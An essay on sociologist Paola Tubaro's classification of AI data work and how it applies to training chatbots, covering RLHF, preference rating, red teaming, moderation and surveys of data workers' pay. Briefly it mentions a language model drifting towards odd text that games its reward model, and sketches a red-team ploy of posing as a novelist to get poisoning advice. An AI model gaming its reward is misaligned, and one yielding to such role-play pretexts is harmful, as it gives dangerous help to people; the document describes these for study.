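# Paola Tubaro on the human labour behind large language models

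## Tubaro's account of AI labour, and how people help train a language model

Paola Tubaro is a sociologist who studies the low-paid and mostly unseen workers who help companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Tubaro trained as an economist and is a research professor at the CNRS, France's national research centre, and a member of CREST, a research centre for economics and statistics near Paris, according to ISRF's *Professor Paola Tubaro*, a funder's biography dated April 2026. Tubaro and Antonio Casilli, of the engineering school Telecom Paris, co-founded Digital Platform Labor (DiPLab), the research programme behind most of this work. Other co-authors include Marion Coville, Maxime Cornet, Clément Le Ludec and Juana Torres Cierpe.

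Their subject is data work, the paid human tasks that generate, label, check or correct the data and outputs of AI systems. Some papers call it micro-work or crowdwork, because companies often split it into small tasks and distribute them online to many people. Tubaro's classification of data work dates from 2020, when the obvious examples of AI systems were voice assistants, search engines and self-driving cars. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became widely used only later, so it is fair to ask how much of the classification applies to them.

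### Trainers, verifiers and imitators

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, asked how much labour goes into making AI. Most of the debate about AI and labour around that time concerned the jobs that AI might destroy in other industries. They argued that the need for human labour in making AI is structural, meaning that AI companies will keep hiring people for this work even once the technology matures. They were disagreeing with technology enthusiasts, who expected the need to fade as software learned to generate and label its own data.

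The evidence came from fieldwork in France in 2017 and 2018. On Foule Factory, a French platform for small online tasks, 908 workers completed a questionnaire. The 2020 paper uses only one of its questions, an open one about the last task each person had done. The researchers invited 72 of these workers to follow-up interviews. They also interviewed 14 French workers on international platforms, three African workers serving French clients, and three clients and platform owners, and they examined the platforms' advertising.

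They expected to find one function, generating and annotating training data, which they named AI preparation. They found plenty of it. Foule Factory workers recorded themselves reading short French sentences aloud, or asking a virtual assistant about the weather in five different ways. Others labelled images. One worker who had to circle the tomatoes in photographs of salads could not imagine why anyone would pay for this. Such labels were needed for supervised learning, the most common technique at the time, in which an algorithm infers a rule from examples that people have already marked with the right answer.

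The interviews revealed two further functions. One is AI verification, in which people check a system's outputs for accuracy or acceptability. A transcriber identified as J. spent six months working on the French version of a virtual assistant. J. listened to clips of users' speech, usually between 3 and 15 seconds long, and corrected errors in the software's transcripts. Other workers scored search results for their relevance to the query. This work happens when the product is already on sale, though the corrections can serve as new training data.

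In AI impersonation, humans do some or all of the work that an AI system is supposed to do. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up selling an email assistant that schedules meetings, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had an algorithm. In May 2019, people were still making up to a quarter of the calls for Google Duplex, an assistant that telephones restaurants to book tables. Some cases were plainly deceptive. An intern at a luxury travel start-up discovered that its "automated" recommendations came from workers in Madagascar, and a rival entrepreneur joked bitterly that "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence". Cost explains much of this. The most precise image annotation cost a few dollars per picture, and a young company could find it cheaper to pay people to do the job than to train a machine.

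Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that real cases often fall between these categories. Someone who corrects an assistant's error while the customer waits is both verifying and impersonating.

Tubaro and colleagues give a reason to expect each function of human labour to last. Developers will keep needing fresh data because conditions change. Somebody will have to check outputs whichever learning technique produced them, even if algorithms that need no labels take over. And companies will use people instead of software wherever people are cheaper. All of this assumes that AI remains a matter of statistical learning from data and that investors keep paying for it.

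The fieldwork is good evidence that the three functions existed, but it cannot establish that they are permanent. That claim is a forecast and rests on argument. It also concerns total demand for labour, which can rise even as each system needs less. The 2020 paper includes examples of such savings, such as software that draws a rough outline around each car in a photograph and leaves the worker to adjust the details. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, cites a business estimate that the market for these human services was worth $3.77 billion in 2024 and will reach $17.1 billion by 2030, and concludes that AI is more labour-intensive than talk of automation suggests, and increasingly so. But the market's value could grow because each hour of work costs more, so these figures do not establish that AI is becoming more labour-intensive.

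The framework has changed little since. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) restates the three functions and again illustrates them with voice-assistant recordings and checks on search results. However, one claim from 2020 is now out of date. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville wrote that reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and error, could serve only specific domains such as games, where a simulation supplies the data. Chatbot developers got around that limit with a method that involved hiring people.

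### From raw text to chatbot

A language model starts out as a program that predicts which words come next. In pre-training, developers run it on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Nobody needs to label the text, because the next word on the page is already the right answer. Human labellers come in at later stages of training, according to *Humans in the AI loop*, Privacy International's explainer on the data-labelling industry.

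Pre-training alone does not produce a usable assistant. The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a pre-trained model tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful ones. The model may also fail to treat a request as something to carry out. When researchers at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, asked their pre-trained model GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story assignments.

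That example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The method is old by the standards of the field, but the paper gives an unusually full account of the work people did.

Contractors first wrote the reply they thought a good assistant would give to each of about 13,000 prompts. Nearly nine in ten of the prompts also came from contractors, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. As with the labelled tomatoes, the algorithm learns from examples that pair an input with a correct output.

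Writing good answers is slow, and people generally find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the next step was preference rating. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine answers from the model. The contractor gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or contained violent content, then ranked the answers from best to worst. The researchers asked for rankings because a ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, that the winner of a comparison need not be a good answer, only better than the alternatives shown.

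The researchers used these comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the human choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

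P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the reward model gives A a 73% chance of being the rater's choice. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%.

Fitting the model means finding scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For every comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and about 1.31 if the rater picked B, in which case the procedure shifts the parameters to raise B's score relative to A's. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model comes to approximate how the raters would have judged answers they never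 saw.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model produced answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A language model can drift towards odd text that scores well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model moved away from its fine-tuned version. The whole sequence of rating, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

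This last step used no human labelling. It ran for 256,000 rounds, each with a new answer, and the reward model scored each answer in place of the raters. RLHF therefore depends on human judgement but also reduces how much of it is needed, so it doesn't clearly support a simple claim that AI needs more labour or less.

OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

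### The people who did the rating

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Only 19 answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds, in which 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. With so few replies, these percentages are at best a rough indication of the team's makeup.

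OpenAI screened the contractors by having candidates flag sensitive passages, rank sample answers and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers favoured candidates who agreed with their labels at least about 75% of the time. Those hired worked from detailed written instructions and could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room. Under these instructions, contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluation.

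Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. (The match with the worked example above is a coincidence.) To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so another contractor might have reversed many of the preferences used to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of these particular workers and to their own, as writers of the instructions, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. Coyne uses the term "extension" for raters applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, and regards testing raters against the designers' own labels as a clear sign of it.

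Forty people is a small workforce compared with the crowds that labelled images in the 2010s, and the present state of the industry can't be inferred from it. Coyne still described RLHF as the dominant method of its kind in June 2026. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it trains on the same sort of comparisons, so raters still do the same task. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8 mentions workers on data work platforms who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", in the passage that ConductAtlas reproduces. A 2026 news story in The Next Web about a safety lapse gives a figure for volume in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That number can't be converted into a headcount, but it is far larger than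 InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts.

Developers have also found substitutes for raters. In mathematics, a program can often produce the comparison by checking which of two answers is correct, and in many other areas a second AI model can judge the answers. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the data for the most popular models, and that a fairly small contract for human preference data costs around $500,000. He writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it, so outsiders cannot tell from public documents whether the human share is growing or shrinking.

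## Where annotation, preference rating and moderation fit in the framework

Tubaro has said little about language models, even in recent papers, so anyone applying the framework to chatbots has only a few passing remarks to start from. Most of the examples are still voice assistants, search engines and labelled images. The abstract of an undated talk, in the French seminar programme *Intervenants séance 2/6*, mentions labelling images, sorting items in lists and transcribing audio, but not chatbots. *The micro-workers behind artificial intelligence* (Torres-Cierpe, Tubaro and Casilli, 2026) keeps preparation, verification and impersonation as the three forms of data workers' labour.

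### Tubaro's remarks on generative AI

In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro gives red teaming as an example of AI verification. She is referring to workers who deliberately probe generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content, to find harmful or faulty outputs. She discusses it in one sentence and relies on other researchers' work. The article is mainly conceptual and analyses no new fieldwork.

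Tubaro says a little more there about content moderation, an older outsourced service in which people classify and remove unacceptable material from social media. Algorithms now share this work with people, who train them, verify their performance and step in when they fall short. These three tasks correspond closely to preparation, verification and impersonation, though Tubaro does not make the parallel explicit. On this reading, the moderation industry includes all three functions and should not be classified under just one.

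Other DiPLab publications use looser categories. *Temps, genre et micro-travail* (Casilli and Tubaro, 2024) lists moderation alongside identifying objects in images as tasks that feed the databases used to develop AI. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), a report Tubaro co-authored, puts "moderators", "data annotators" and "AI reviewers" in a single category of workers. These groupings are too broad. A moderator who deletes a violent video cleans up a social network, but this becomes data work only if somebody also uses the decision to train, check or correct an AI system.

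Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) write in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* that data work was a key ingredient in developing the language model behind ChatGPT. Their source is a January 2023 report by Billy Perrigo in TIME, not their own surveys. According to TIME, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company. Sama's workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech for a take-home wage of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for such material, which it built into ChatGPT.

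The Kenyan workers read the same kind of material as moderators, but in Tubaro's terms they were doing AI preparation, because they produced examples to train an algorithm. The TIME report is also better evidence about the filter around ChatGPT than about the language model inside it. The work of the contractors who wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, would have supported the claim more directly.

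Tubaro does not seem to have said where preference rating, or RLHF more generally, fits in the framework. The nearest statement comes from Casilli alone, in the undated interview *Behind every algorithm*. Casilli defines this labour as the preparation, verification and sometimes imitation of AI, or "everything to do with training, quality control and model alignment". Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and RLHF is a standard method for it, but Casilli does not say which of these functions covers alignment. Placing preference rating therefore means extending Tubaro's definitions to it.

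### The people behind one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. The right answer is no, because the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas. Several people may have helped the chatbot give that answer.

A contractor may have written a good reply to a similar question about bleach, for the developer to use in supervised fine-tuning. This looks like AI preparation, because a person generates an example and an algorithm learns from it. It also fits Tubaro's definition of AI impersonation, because the contractor is doing the chatbot's job. Tubaro and colleagues note in *Where does AI come from?* that impersonation can be the first step in building a machine-learning system, as it was at the start-up Julie Desk, whose founders began by answering customers by hand. A sensible dividing line is whether a customer receives the human's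 answer. Preparation is therefore the better label for the contractor's work, since the reply goes into a training set, whereas Julie Desk's customers received the founders' answers.

Next, the model produces two answers. One says the mixture is safe if diluted, and the other warns against it. A rater picks the warning. The rater has checked two outputs for accuracy, which is verification, and has also supplied a comparison for fitting the reward model, which is preparation. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville found this overlap in 2020 in the work of J., a transcriber whose corrections to a voice assistant could become training data. But J. was checking a product that customers already used, and the training data was a by-product. Preference rating is done to produce training data, and nobody goes back to fix the answer that recommended diluting. Raters spend their day verifying, but if work is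 classified by its purpose, preference rating belongs under AI preparation.

Unpaid users make similar judgements. Just Tech's *Data work and its layers of invisibility* notes that ChatGPT asks users for a thumbs up or down, and argues that such feedback improves models and saves companies millions in verification work. Torres-Cierpe and colleagues give users a separate set of labels: classification, monetisation and automation. A user's click and a paid rater's very similar click thus fall into different parts of their scheme. This is reasonable in a sociology of labour, where it matters who gets paid, but it means the three functions leave out some of the human judgement that goes into a chatbot.

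A red teamer would approach the bleach question differently, perhaps by posing as a novelist and asking how a character might poison someone with household products. If the chatbot helps, the worker has found a fault, and Tubaro's label of verification fits well. The developer may then use the conversation to train the model to refuse such requests, in which case the red teamer has also done some preparation. But here the check is useful even without further training, because a developer who learns that a model gives dangerous help can delay the release or add a filter.

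After a chatbot is released, an automatic filter may scan conversations for signs that a user wants to hurt somebody. This is content moderation, and Casilli counts chatbot moderators among data workers. People label messages as dangerous or harmless to train the filter, as they did in Kenya, and others check samples of its decisions. A person may also decide cases the filter can't resolve, such as a question about poison that could come from a worried parent or a poisoner.

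Whether that last job counts as impersonation depends on the definition. In *The dual footprint*, Tubaro includes people who "accompany" an algorithm as well as those who replace it, so the person deciding hard cases would qualify. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), which applied the framework to outsourcing firms, describes impersonation more narrowly, as an undisclosed practice that makes workers hard to tell apart from algorithms. By that definition, a company that tells its users about human review is not practising impersonation. The broader definition covers more of what moderators do but does not separate deception from routine backup, while the narrower one captures what was objectionable about the travel start-up's "automated" recommendations from Madagascar.

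### Checking a model before its release

The order of events in this example differs from that in the 2025 papers. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro and colleagues write that verification happens "once the AI solution has been released" and compare it to customer support. The Latin America paper describes it as manual checks "at the end". But InstructGPT's raters compared answers while the model was still in training, and developers want red teamers to find dangerous faults before the public does.

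In *The dual footprint*, Tubaro words the point differently, placing verification "at the stage of inference". Inference means running a trained model to get an output. This includes producing answers for raters and red teamers, so the phrase could cover checks before release. But elsewhere in the article Tubaro explains inference as the use of a system "when it is ready", which for a language model mainly means answering users' queries, and this brings back the original difficulty.

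The timing fairly described the cases from 2017 and 2018, when J. was correcting a voice assistant already on sale, but it isn't essential to the framework. *The Data-Production Dispositif* calls the functions "moments" in the production of AI but defines verification as evaluating algorithmic outputs. Under that definition, the evaluation can take place at any time, and a single task can serve two functions. Adopting it seems the easiest fix, though it means no longer picturing AI production as a line with preparation at one end and verification at the other.

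James Muldoon and colleagues avoid some of the trouble in *A Typology of Artificial Intelligence Data Work* (2024) by dividing the work into data preparation and model evaluation. A red teamer who tests an unreleased chatbot is clearly evaluating a model, so their classification covers this work without changes. Preference rating is as hard for them to classify as it is for Tubaro, because the rater evaluates a model in order to prepare data. Their fieldwork included an outsourcing centre that specialised in computer vision, so language models were not the obvious starting point for their classification either.

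The main advantage of Tubaro's framework is that it includes people who secretly do the AI system's job, who have no obvious place in Muldoon and colleagues' two categories. This matters for the surveillance cameras that Tubaro and colleagues discuss, which French shops bought to detect shoplifting automatically while workers in Madagascar watched the footage. It matters less for a chatbot such as ChatGPT, because a company could hardly have people type replies to millions of users within seconds, although people may still review the difficult cases. Muldoon and colleagues' simpler division is therefore nearly as useful for describing the training and testing of language models.

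### Replacing human raters

The choice of category also affects how well Tubaro's argument that human labour will last applies to each task. In 2020, Tubaro and colleagues argued that this labour would not vanish, because developers would keep needing fresh data (preparation) and somebody would have to check the outputs (verification). If preference rating is a kind of preparation, only the first reason applies to it, and a developer who can get good comparisons from a machine has no further reason to hire raters.

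Developers have been trying to do this for years. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), trained a chatbot to be less harmful using comparisons made by another AI model. People wrote a short list of principles, and the judging model used them to choose between answers. On the bleach question, it could prefer the warning because one principle is to choose the less harmful answer. Writing the principles takes far fewer hours than having people judge every pair of answers for harmfulness, but the researchers still used human ratings to teach the chatbot to be helpful.

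Where a program can check the answer, the developer may not need anyone to judge it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, with rewards from simple rules that checked whether a final answer was correct and in the right format. Nobody wrote demonstrations of the reasoning for this stage or rated the attempts. The model's success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

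However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek first trained the model it later released on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which human annotators had helped to tidy up. For questions without a checkable answer, it also used reward models fitted to preferences. So people returned to the process, but in a smaller role than in InstructGPT.

These results count against the strongest versions of the claim that AI will always need more people. Casilli has made that claim more boldly than Tubaro. His 2024 interview with Soziopolis is titled, without qualification, *The more AI progresses, the greater the need for human labor*. AFP (2025) reports his view that people will have to verify the data for new generative models as long as the technology is "based on automated learning". R1-Zero learned automatically, yet no human verified its attempts.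 People had written many of the problems and answers, but a developer can reuse a mathematics problem any number of times without paying anyone again.

Verification is harder to hand over to AI. If an AI model judges the answers, the developer still has to check its judgements, and for questions of taste or harm the usual standard is what people think. A judging model that wrongly approves of diluted bleach and vinegar would pass its mistake on to every model trained with it. Tubaro's argument that somebody must check the outputs therefore still holds, although people would now be checking the judge's outputs. But a developer can check a judge on a sample of cases, so human verification could remain indispensable while taking fewer and fewer hours per model.

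Public documents do not show how far the replacement has gone. DeepSeek's work is evidence that a developer can drop human ratings for a large part of training, at least in mathematics and programming. But the 133 million contractor chats in the 2026 news story about Anthropic suggest that a leading developer was still paying for a great deal of human input, although those chats were not necessarily ratings.

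Also in 2026, the sociologist Julián Posada published a book on Venezuelan data workers. In the introduction to *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, an interview about the book, Hendrix (2026) writes that gig-style terms are spreading "even to doctors and lawyers". Demand for people whose time is expensive would make sense if machines were taking over the easier judgements first, but this is a guess. We can't work out the human share of all feedback from either the chats or the spread of gig terms.

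### The forecast of growth

Tubaro's claim that AI is increasingly labour-intensive concerns the whole market rather than each model, and the evidence for it is thin. In the Latin America paper, Tubaro and colleagues say that demand is growing and cite an industry source from 2022, but ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year. *The dual footprint* cites a market forecast from the consultancy Grand View Research. AFP reports rounded figures from the same consultancy, so it does not independently confirm the forecast.

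The forecast implies that the market will grow about 4.5 times between 2024 and 2030, or nearly 29% a year. If clients paid the same for each hour of work, hours would also grow 4.5 times. If the price of an hour doubled, hours would grow about 2.3 times, and they would stay level only if the price rose 4.5 times. A price rise that large would be surprising for an unchanged task, but less so if the market were moving from people who label images for a few dollars an hour to doctors who assess medical answers. Part of the money also goes to intermediaries and perhaps to labelling software, and the headline figures do not separate language models from self-driving cars or other uses.

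The forecast gives some reason to expect more paid human work in total, provided that it comes true and prices do not rise too steeply. It gives no reason to think that a typical language model needs more human work than its predecessor did, because a growing number of models could account for all of the increase.

Growth in the market would not necessarily mean more work for each worker. Casilli and Tubaro cite a World Bank estimate that about 16 million people worldwide do this kind of work, after a strong expansion during the COVID-19 crisis. They report that demand has not kept up with the number of workers, and that the surplus pushes pay down. Many workers could therefore be waiting for tasks much of the time even if clients' total spending rises every year.

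## What the surveys and interviews of data workers found

DiPLab's surveys cover who takes small online tasks, what they earn and why they accept the pay, but none separates work on language models from other data work. Most respondents were young and well educated, and most earned little. The shares of women and of people who make their living from the work vary widely between countries.

### How the researchers found the workers

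Workers on these platforms are anonymous, so researchers have no list to sample from. DiPLab usually registered as a client on a marketplace platform, a website that matches clients with workers task by task, and offered its questionnaire as a paid task. For the Latin America comparison, Tubaro and colleagues did this on the US-based platform Microworkers in December 2020 and January 2021, and on the German platform Clickworker in spring 2022. They collected 1,675 responses in Spanish-speaking Latin America, including 220 from Argentina and 214 from Venezuela, and interviewed 62 workers. In January 2023 they put a Portuguese version on Microworkers and received 477 responses from Brazil, where they had already interviewed 15 people found through social media groups.

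*Hacer changas, cobrar en dólares* (Longo, Fernández Massi and colleagues, 2024), which Tubaro co-authored, examines the Argentine data more closely and describes the precautions taken in the survey. The platform Microworkers showed the task to about 10,000 people who had completed at least one job in the previous six months. The researchers read every response before paying and let people revise poor ones. They surveyed the two platforms at different times because they could not tell whether two accounts belonged to the same person.

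Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, compared Venezuela and Brazil with France and Madagascar. The French data came from Foule Factory, the platform in Tubaro's 2020 paper. In Madagascar, many people lack the internet access to work from home, so the researchers went to small companies in 2021 and 2022. They distributed 296 questionnaires to workers and interviewed 147 workers and managers at ten firms. The Malagasy sample is quite different from the others because these respondents were company employees.

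The report on Egypt by Raymond and colleagues is dated 2025–2026, but its survey ran on Microworkers from May to September 2024 and on Clickworker in August 2024. The survey received 639 complete and 308 partial responses. Ten focus groups with 26 participants followed, nearly all in 2025.

The table combines the figures from the Latin America comparison, the four-country chapter and the Egyptian report.

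| Country | Survey dates | Questionnaires | Women | University degree | Data work is main income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2018 | 909 | majority | about 40% | under a third |
| Argentina | 2020–21 and 2022 | 220 | 30% | 41% | 31% |
| Venezuela | 2020–21 and 2022 | 214 | 36% | 63% | 75% |
| Madagascar | 2021–22 | 296 | under a third | about 75% | usually |
| Brazil | January 2023 | 477 | 64% | 43% | 34% |
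| Egypt | May–September 2024 | 639 | 24% | 74% | no comparable figure |

Some of these numbers differ between publications. The four-country chapter counts 283 Venezuelan questionnaires, probably because it includes people who answered a follow-up survey. In *Fabricar os dados*, Braz, Tubaro and Casilli (2024) report that 49.5% of the same 477 Brazilian respondents are graduates. They also describe data work as the only source of income for about a third of these respondents, whereas the Latin America comparison calls it the main source. The Egyptian report gives the share with at least a bachelor's degree as 70%, but its counts, 496 out of 671, come to 74%.

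### Why gender and dependence on the income differ

Casilli and colleagues attribute the differences to what other work people could get. In Venezuela, inflation had destroyed the value of local wages, so even engineers turned to online tasks that paid in dollars. Competition was fierce and favoured people with technical skills and plenty of time. Workers wrote bits of code to speed up tasks, and some disguised their location to get better-paid ones. Most who succeeded were young men, while women with care duties had less time to keep up.

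In Brazil and France, the platforms attracted people with poor options in the ordinary labour market, especially mothers who needed to work from home. Among the Brazilian respondents, almost two thirds of the women were responsible for children, compared with less than half of the men. Almost 40% of the women relied on data work as their main income, compared with 24% of the men. In France, more than one in five respondents lived below the poverty line, and women often had part-time jobs that paid too little.

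Argentina had higher output per person than Brazil in 2022, yet 70% of its respondents were men, so it does not fit a simple contrast between poorer and richer countries. Tubaro and colleagues attribute this to Argentina's restrictions on buying foreign currency. In 2022, a dollar sold on parallel markets for about twice the official rate on average. Data workers who wanted that rate had to use virtual wallets, cryptocurrency or informal dealers, and the Argentines who already used these channels were mostly young men. More than half of the Argentine respondents saved their earnings, while 68% of the Venezuelans spent theirs on necessities.

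This is plausible, but the researchers fitted an explanation to each country after seeing the results. Egypt seems to need a different explanation again. Raymond and colleagues suggest that worries about online safety, weak legal protection and cultural constraints keep women away, though they did not test this in their survey. The Egyptian women who did take part were twice as likely as the men to have no other job (21% against 10%). They were also more likely to check for new tasks more than once a day (51% against 38%).

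The Latin America comparison also links data work to informality, which usually means work outside labour law and social protection. The evidence is clearest for Brazil, where half of the respondents had held at least two informal jobs and 12% had one at the time. The paper gives no such figure for Argentina, and its argument there is mostly about unofficial currency exchange. For Venezuela, it emphasises online groups in which workers taught one another how to use the platforms. These are real features of the workers' lives, but calling them all "informal" makes the three countries sound more alike than they are.

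### Graduates doing simple tasks

The education figures are striking because most of the tasks need no degree. Access to a computer partly explains them. Only 3% of the Argentine respondents did their tasks on a phone because they had no computer, while about 61% of Argentina's population did not use a computer at all, according to Longo and colleagues. People who can find an international platform, register and withdraw their earnings are bound to be better educated than average.

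The workers still use their education. Tubaro and colleagues found that Venezuelans used their skills mainly to get round power cuts, old equipment and payment restrictions, and to work out what clients wanted. Torres-Cierpe and colleagues argue that the tasks themselves also draw on knowledge, moral judgement and emotion. One participant in the Egyptian focus groups refused tasks on moral grounds, which offers some support for this argument. Another wondered whether to leave an engineering degree off a profile, because some workers thought hiding their qualifications would bring more work.

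### What the workers earned

Average monthly earnings from data work were $83 in Argentina, $112 in Brazil and $70 in Venezuela. These averages overstate what the typical worker earned. Longo and colleagues report that half of the Argentine respondents had earned less than $52.50 in three months, or $17.50 a month, so the average was almost five times the median. About a third were newcomers who had not yet reached the minimum for a withdrawal.

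Workers could not earn much more by working harder, because the tasks ran out. Argentine interviewees could often finish everything available in a couple of hours and then had to try another platform. One woman who had lost other options during the pandemic worked from morning to night across several sites for about $200 a month. A man who managed computer servers recalled taking painkillers for the headaches.

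Braz and colleagues found that data workers in Brazil earned an average of about $1.80 an hour for 15 and a half hours a week. They note that this is close to what Kenyan workers earned for labelling violent text for OpenAI. The comparison is only about pay, because the survey doesn't show that the Brazilians did similar work. Brazilian women earned slightly more than men, partly because they logged in more often.

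Egyptian respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, against a minimum wage of about $147. But they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, and nearly half had another job. They averaged $1.22 an hour, slightly above the $1.01 that the report gives as Egypt's average hourly rate. Forty hours a week at $1.22 would pay about $211 a month, well over the minimum wage. The monthly comparison therefore shows that data work was a poor substitute for a full-time job, not that its hourly pay was below the minimum wage.

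Workers' earnings also often varied sharply from month to month, and one worker described waiting 39 days for Clickworker to release a payment, then facing further delays. The report gives three-month earnings of $54 for men and $49 for women, which are inconsistent with its average of $58.76 a month unless they are also monthly figures.

### Did pay in Egypt fall?

Raymond and colleagues compare their $1.22 with $4.43, which they call the 2018 average for developing countries in a report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The ILO's report does not support this comparison, which would imply a fall of 72%.

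Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018), in *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, surveyed 3,500 workers in 75 countries in 2015 and 2017. The $4.43 is the 2017 average hourly pay for all workers on five platforms, including Americans, and it counts only paid time. When unpaid time, such as searching for tasks, is included, the average is $3.31 and the median is $2.16. For Africa, the average including unpaid time was $1.33, the figure Tubaro and colleagues use in the Latin America comparison.

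Egyptian pay looks about 8% lower than the ILO's African average of $1.33 an hour. Even this comparison is rough, because the Egyptian report does not explain whether its hourly figure includes unpaid time, and the ILO's average covers a whole continent. Raymond and colleagues also write that hourly rates "remain frozen", which fits the African figure much better than the figure they cite.

Another of their comparisons with the ILO has a similar problem. They say that only 12% of Egyptians with a formal job alongside data work were in high-skilled occupations, compared with 65% in Latin America. But the 12% is 81 people out of 666, and the report elsewhere counts only 370 respondents with such a job. Out of 370, the share would be 22%, which is still low.

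### What the samples can show

Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that a sample can hardly be statistically representative when nobody knows how many people use a platform or who they are. A paid questionnaire reaches people who are looking for tasks while it is open and are willing to answer more than 100 questions. It will tend to miss those who have given up, those who find better work elsewhere and those employed by data companies. So the 64% share of women found in Brazil applies to a group of Microworkers users and may be wrong for Brazilian data workers in general.

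Recruitment can also affect which platforms respondents report using. In Egypt, the most common was UHRS, Microsoft's system for small tasks that improve its AI models, which 385 respondents had used. Workers reach UHRS through intermediaries such as Clickworker, and almost half of the responses came from Clickworker. The two Egyptian surveys also overlapped in time, so some people may have answered both. The Latin American researchers had tried to avoid this.

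The number of answers also varies by question, so the percentages don't all describe the same group of people. The Egyptian figure of 76% men is based on 636 people. The figure of 15% working seven days a week is based on 709, more than the number who completed the survey. The claim that 95% lived with minors is based on only 207.

Comparisons within a sample are more reliable. If mothers in Brazil depend more on the income than men who answered the same questionnaire, that contrast can still be meaningful even though the total number of workers is unknown. Comparisons between countries are weaker, even with nearly identical questions, because the surveys were run at different times. The first Latin American survey ran during the pandemic, when many people were stuck at home. The follow-up in 2022 found high turnover, though less in Argentina and Venezuela than elsewhere in the region.

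Other ways of recruiting have their own biases. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed Kenyan data workers in December 2025 through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. The five-minute questionnaire covered pay, hours, graphic content and links to large technology companies. This can reach people whom a task on Microworkers would miss, but workers who join a collective may have more grievances than those who don't.

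### How much of this was work on language models?

Much of the work may not have been for AI. In the ILO's survey, only 8% of workers did tasks associated with training AI, while 65% answered surveys or took part in experiments. When Longo and colleagues logged on from Argentina, they mostly found requests to like posts, subscribe to channels, search for particular terms and test websites. The Egyptian report counts such tasks as data work because clicks and likes feed recommendation algorithms, but this stretches the term too far. A person paid to like a video is producing fake popularity, which probably makes the recommendations worse.

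The dates of the surveys also make their findings harder to apply to language models. The French, Malagasy, Argentine and Venezuelan questionnaires came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the Brazilian one followed it by about two months. Braz and colleagues say that language models depend on the same human work as other AI, but their survey results do not separate tasks for these models from other work. The workers they describe transcribed audio, rated advertisements, improved search results and moderated social media.

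The Egyptian survey is the most likely to include language-model work because it took place in 2024. Respondents named platforms including Remotasks and Outlier, both connected with Scale AI, which helped OpenAI find raters for InstructGPT. Outlier recruits people to write and judge chatbot answers. But the report gives no separate figures on pay, education or tasks for Outlier's users, so it is unclear whether they resemble the other respondents.

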